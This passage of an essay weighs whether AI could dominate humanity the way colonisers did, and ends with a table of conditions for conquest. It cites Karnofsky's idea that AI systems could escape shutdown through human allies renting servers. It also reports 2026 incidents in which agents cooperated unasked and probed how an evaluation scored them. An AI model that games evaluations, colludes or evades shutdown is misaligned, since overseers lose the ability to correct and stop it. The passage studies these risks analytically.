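For a week after the attack, the developer did not know what its systems had done, and the agents had cooperated on something nobody had asked for. But people then stopped them, whereas Atahualpa's successors could not have halted Spanish reinforcements for two weeks while they considered what to do. People can stop a system only while they know where it is running and control the computers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems could probably escape shutdown, for example by getting human allies to rent servers for them. None of the 2026 incidents came close to such an escape.

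### Whether the aims conflict

The Spaniards wanted silver and labour, and British settlers wanted land. What they wanted belonged to other people, so they could do great harm without hating anyone. Grace illustrates the same point with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but only while there was enough energy for both projects.

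An AI system would need broad, long-term aims to come into such conflict with humanity. Grace doubts that useful systems must have them. A thermostat regulates temperature without taking control of the power supply, and a chess player has no reason to spend a timed game acquiring property. If systems that pursue a goal by every possible means are dangerous, customers have a reason to prefer ones that don't. She also thinks AI could learn human values quite accurately, since image generators have learned what faces look like and rarely leave out the nose. But a system can do well on ordinary cases and still fail in a situation unlike its training, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

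Part of Grace's argument is also out of date. In 2022 she could imagine that most demand would be for systems that turn one input into one output. By 2026 companies were training agents to finish long projects, and The Next Web cites a METR finding that one Claude model could sustain work for at least 16 hours. Long tasks give a system more opportunities to choose harmful means, even if it has no goals beyond the task.

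The harm in the Hugging Face attack seems to have come from the agents' means rather than their goal. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. In Social Europe's *Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu blames the way laboratories train their models and says the agents took part because their peers were doing so. This is closer to a coloniser's indifference than to a plan for conquest. The Spaniards also had aims that lasted for generations and passed from one expedition to the next. Nobody has shown that current AI systems share any lasting aim, although a system that hid one well would be hard to distinguish from a system that had none.

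The conflict may also be partly between people. In a discussion collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". Gans quotes him asking about the human objectives that AI is supposed to follow: "Which humans? Whose objectives?" An AI system that faithfully served its owners could still help them take what others have, and in that case the owners would be the closest counterpart to the colonisers.

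In the table, confidence means how well the evidence supports the entry under "Status in AI".

| Cause | Condition it needed | Status in AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long separation | Two societies developed apart | Absent, because people build AI from their own data | High |
| Wide technological gap | The weaker side could not copy the technology in time | Partly present: people share the tools but work more slowly | Moderate |
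| Accidental epidemic | Newcomers carried a disease that mostly spared them | Absent | High |
| More people to learn from | One side could not use the other's discoveries | Copies share easily, but people can use most of what they produce | Moderate |
| Rulers' need for labour | Rulers could not easily replace their workers | People still have this protection, but AI could remove it | Moderate; low on timing |
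| Local allies | Divided locals bargained with an outsider who kept the gains | Divisions exist, but AI systems do not yet bargain for themselves | Moderate |
| Competition between rivals | Similar rivals spent heavily on one prize | Partly present among developers | Moderate |
| Conflicting aims | Newcomers wanted what the locals had, for a long time | Harmful actions have occurred, but nobody has shown lasting aims | Low |
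| No control over the newcomer | The weaker side could not shape or stop it | Mostly absent: people train AI and can pause it, but may notice problems late | Moderate for now; low for later systems |
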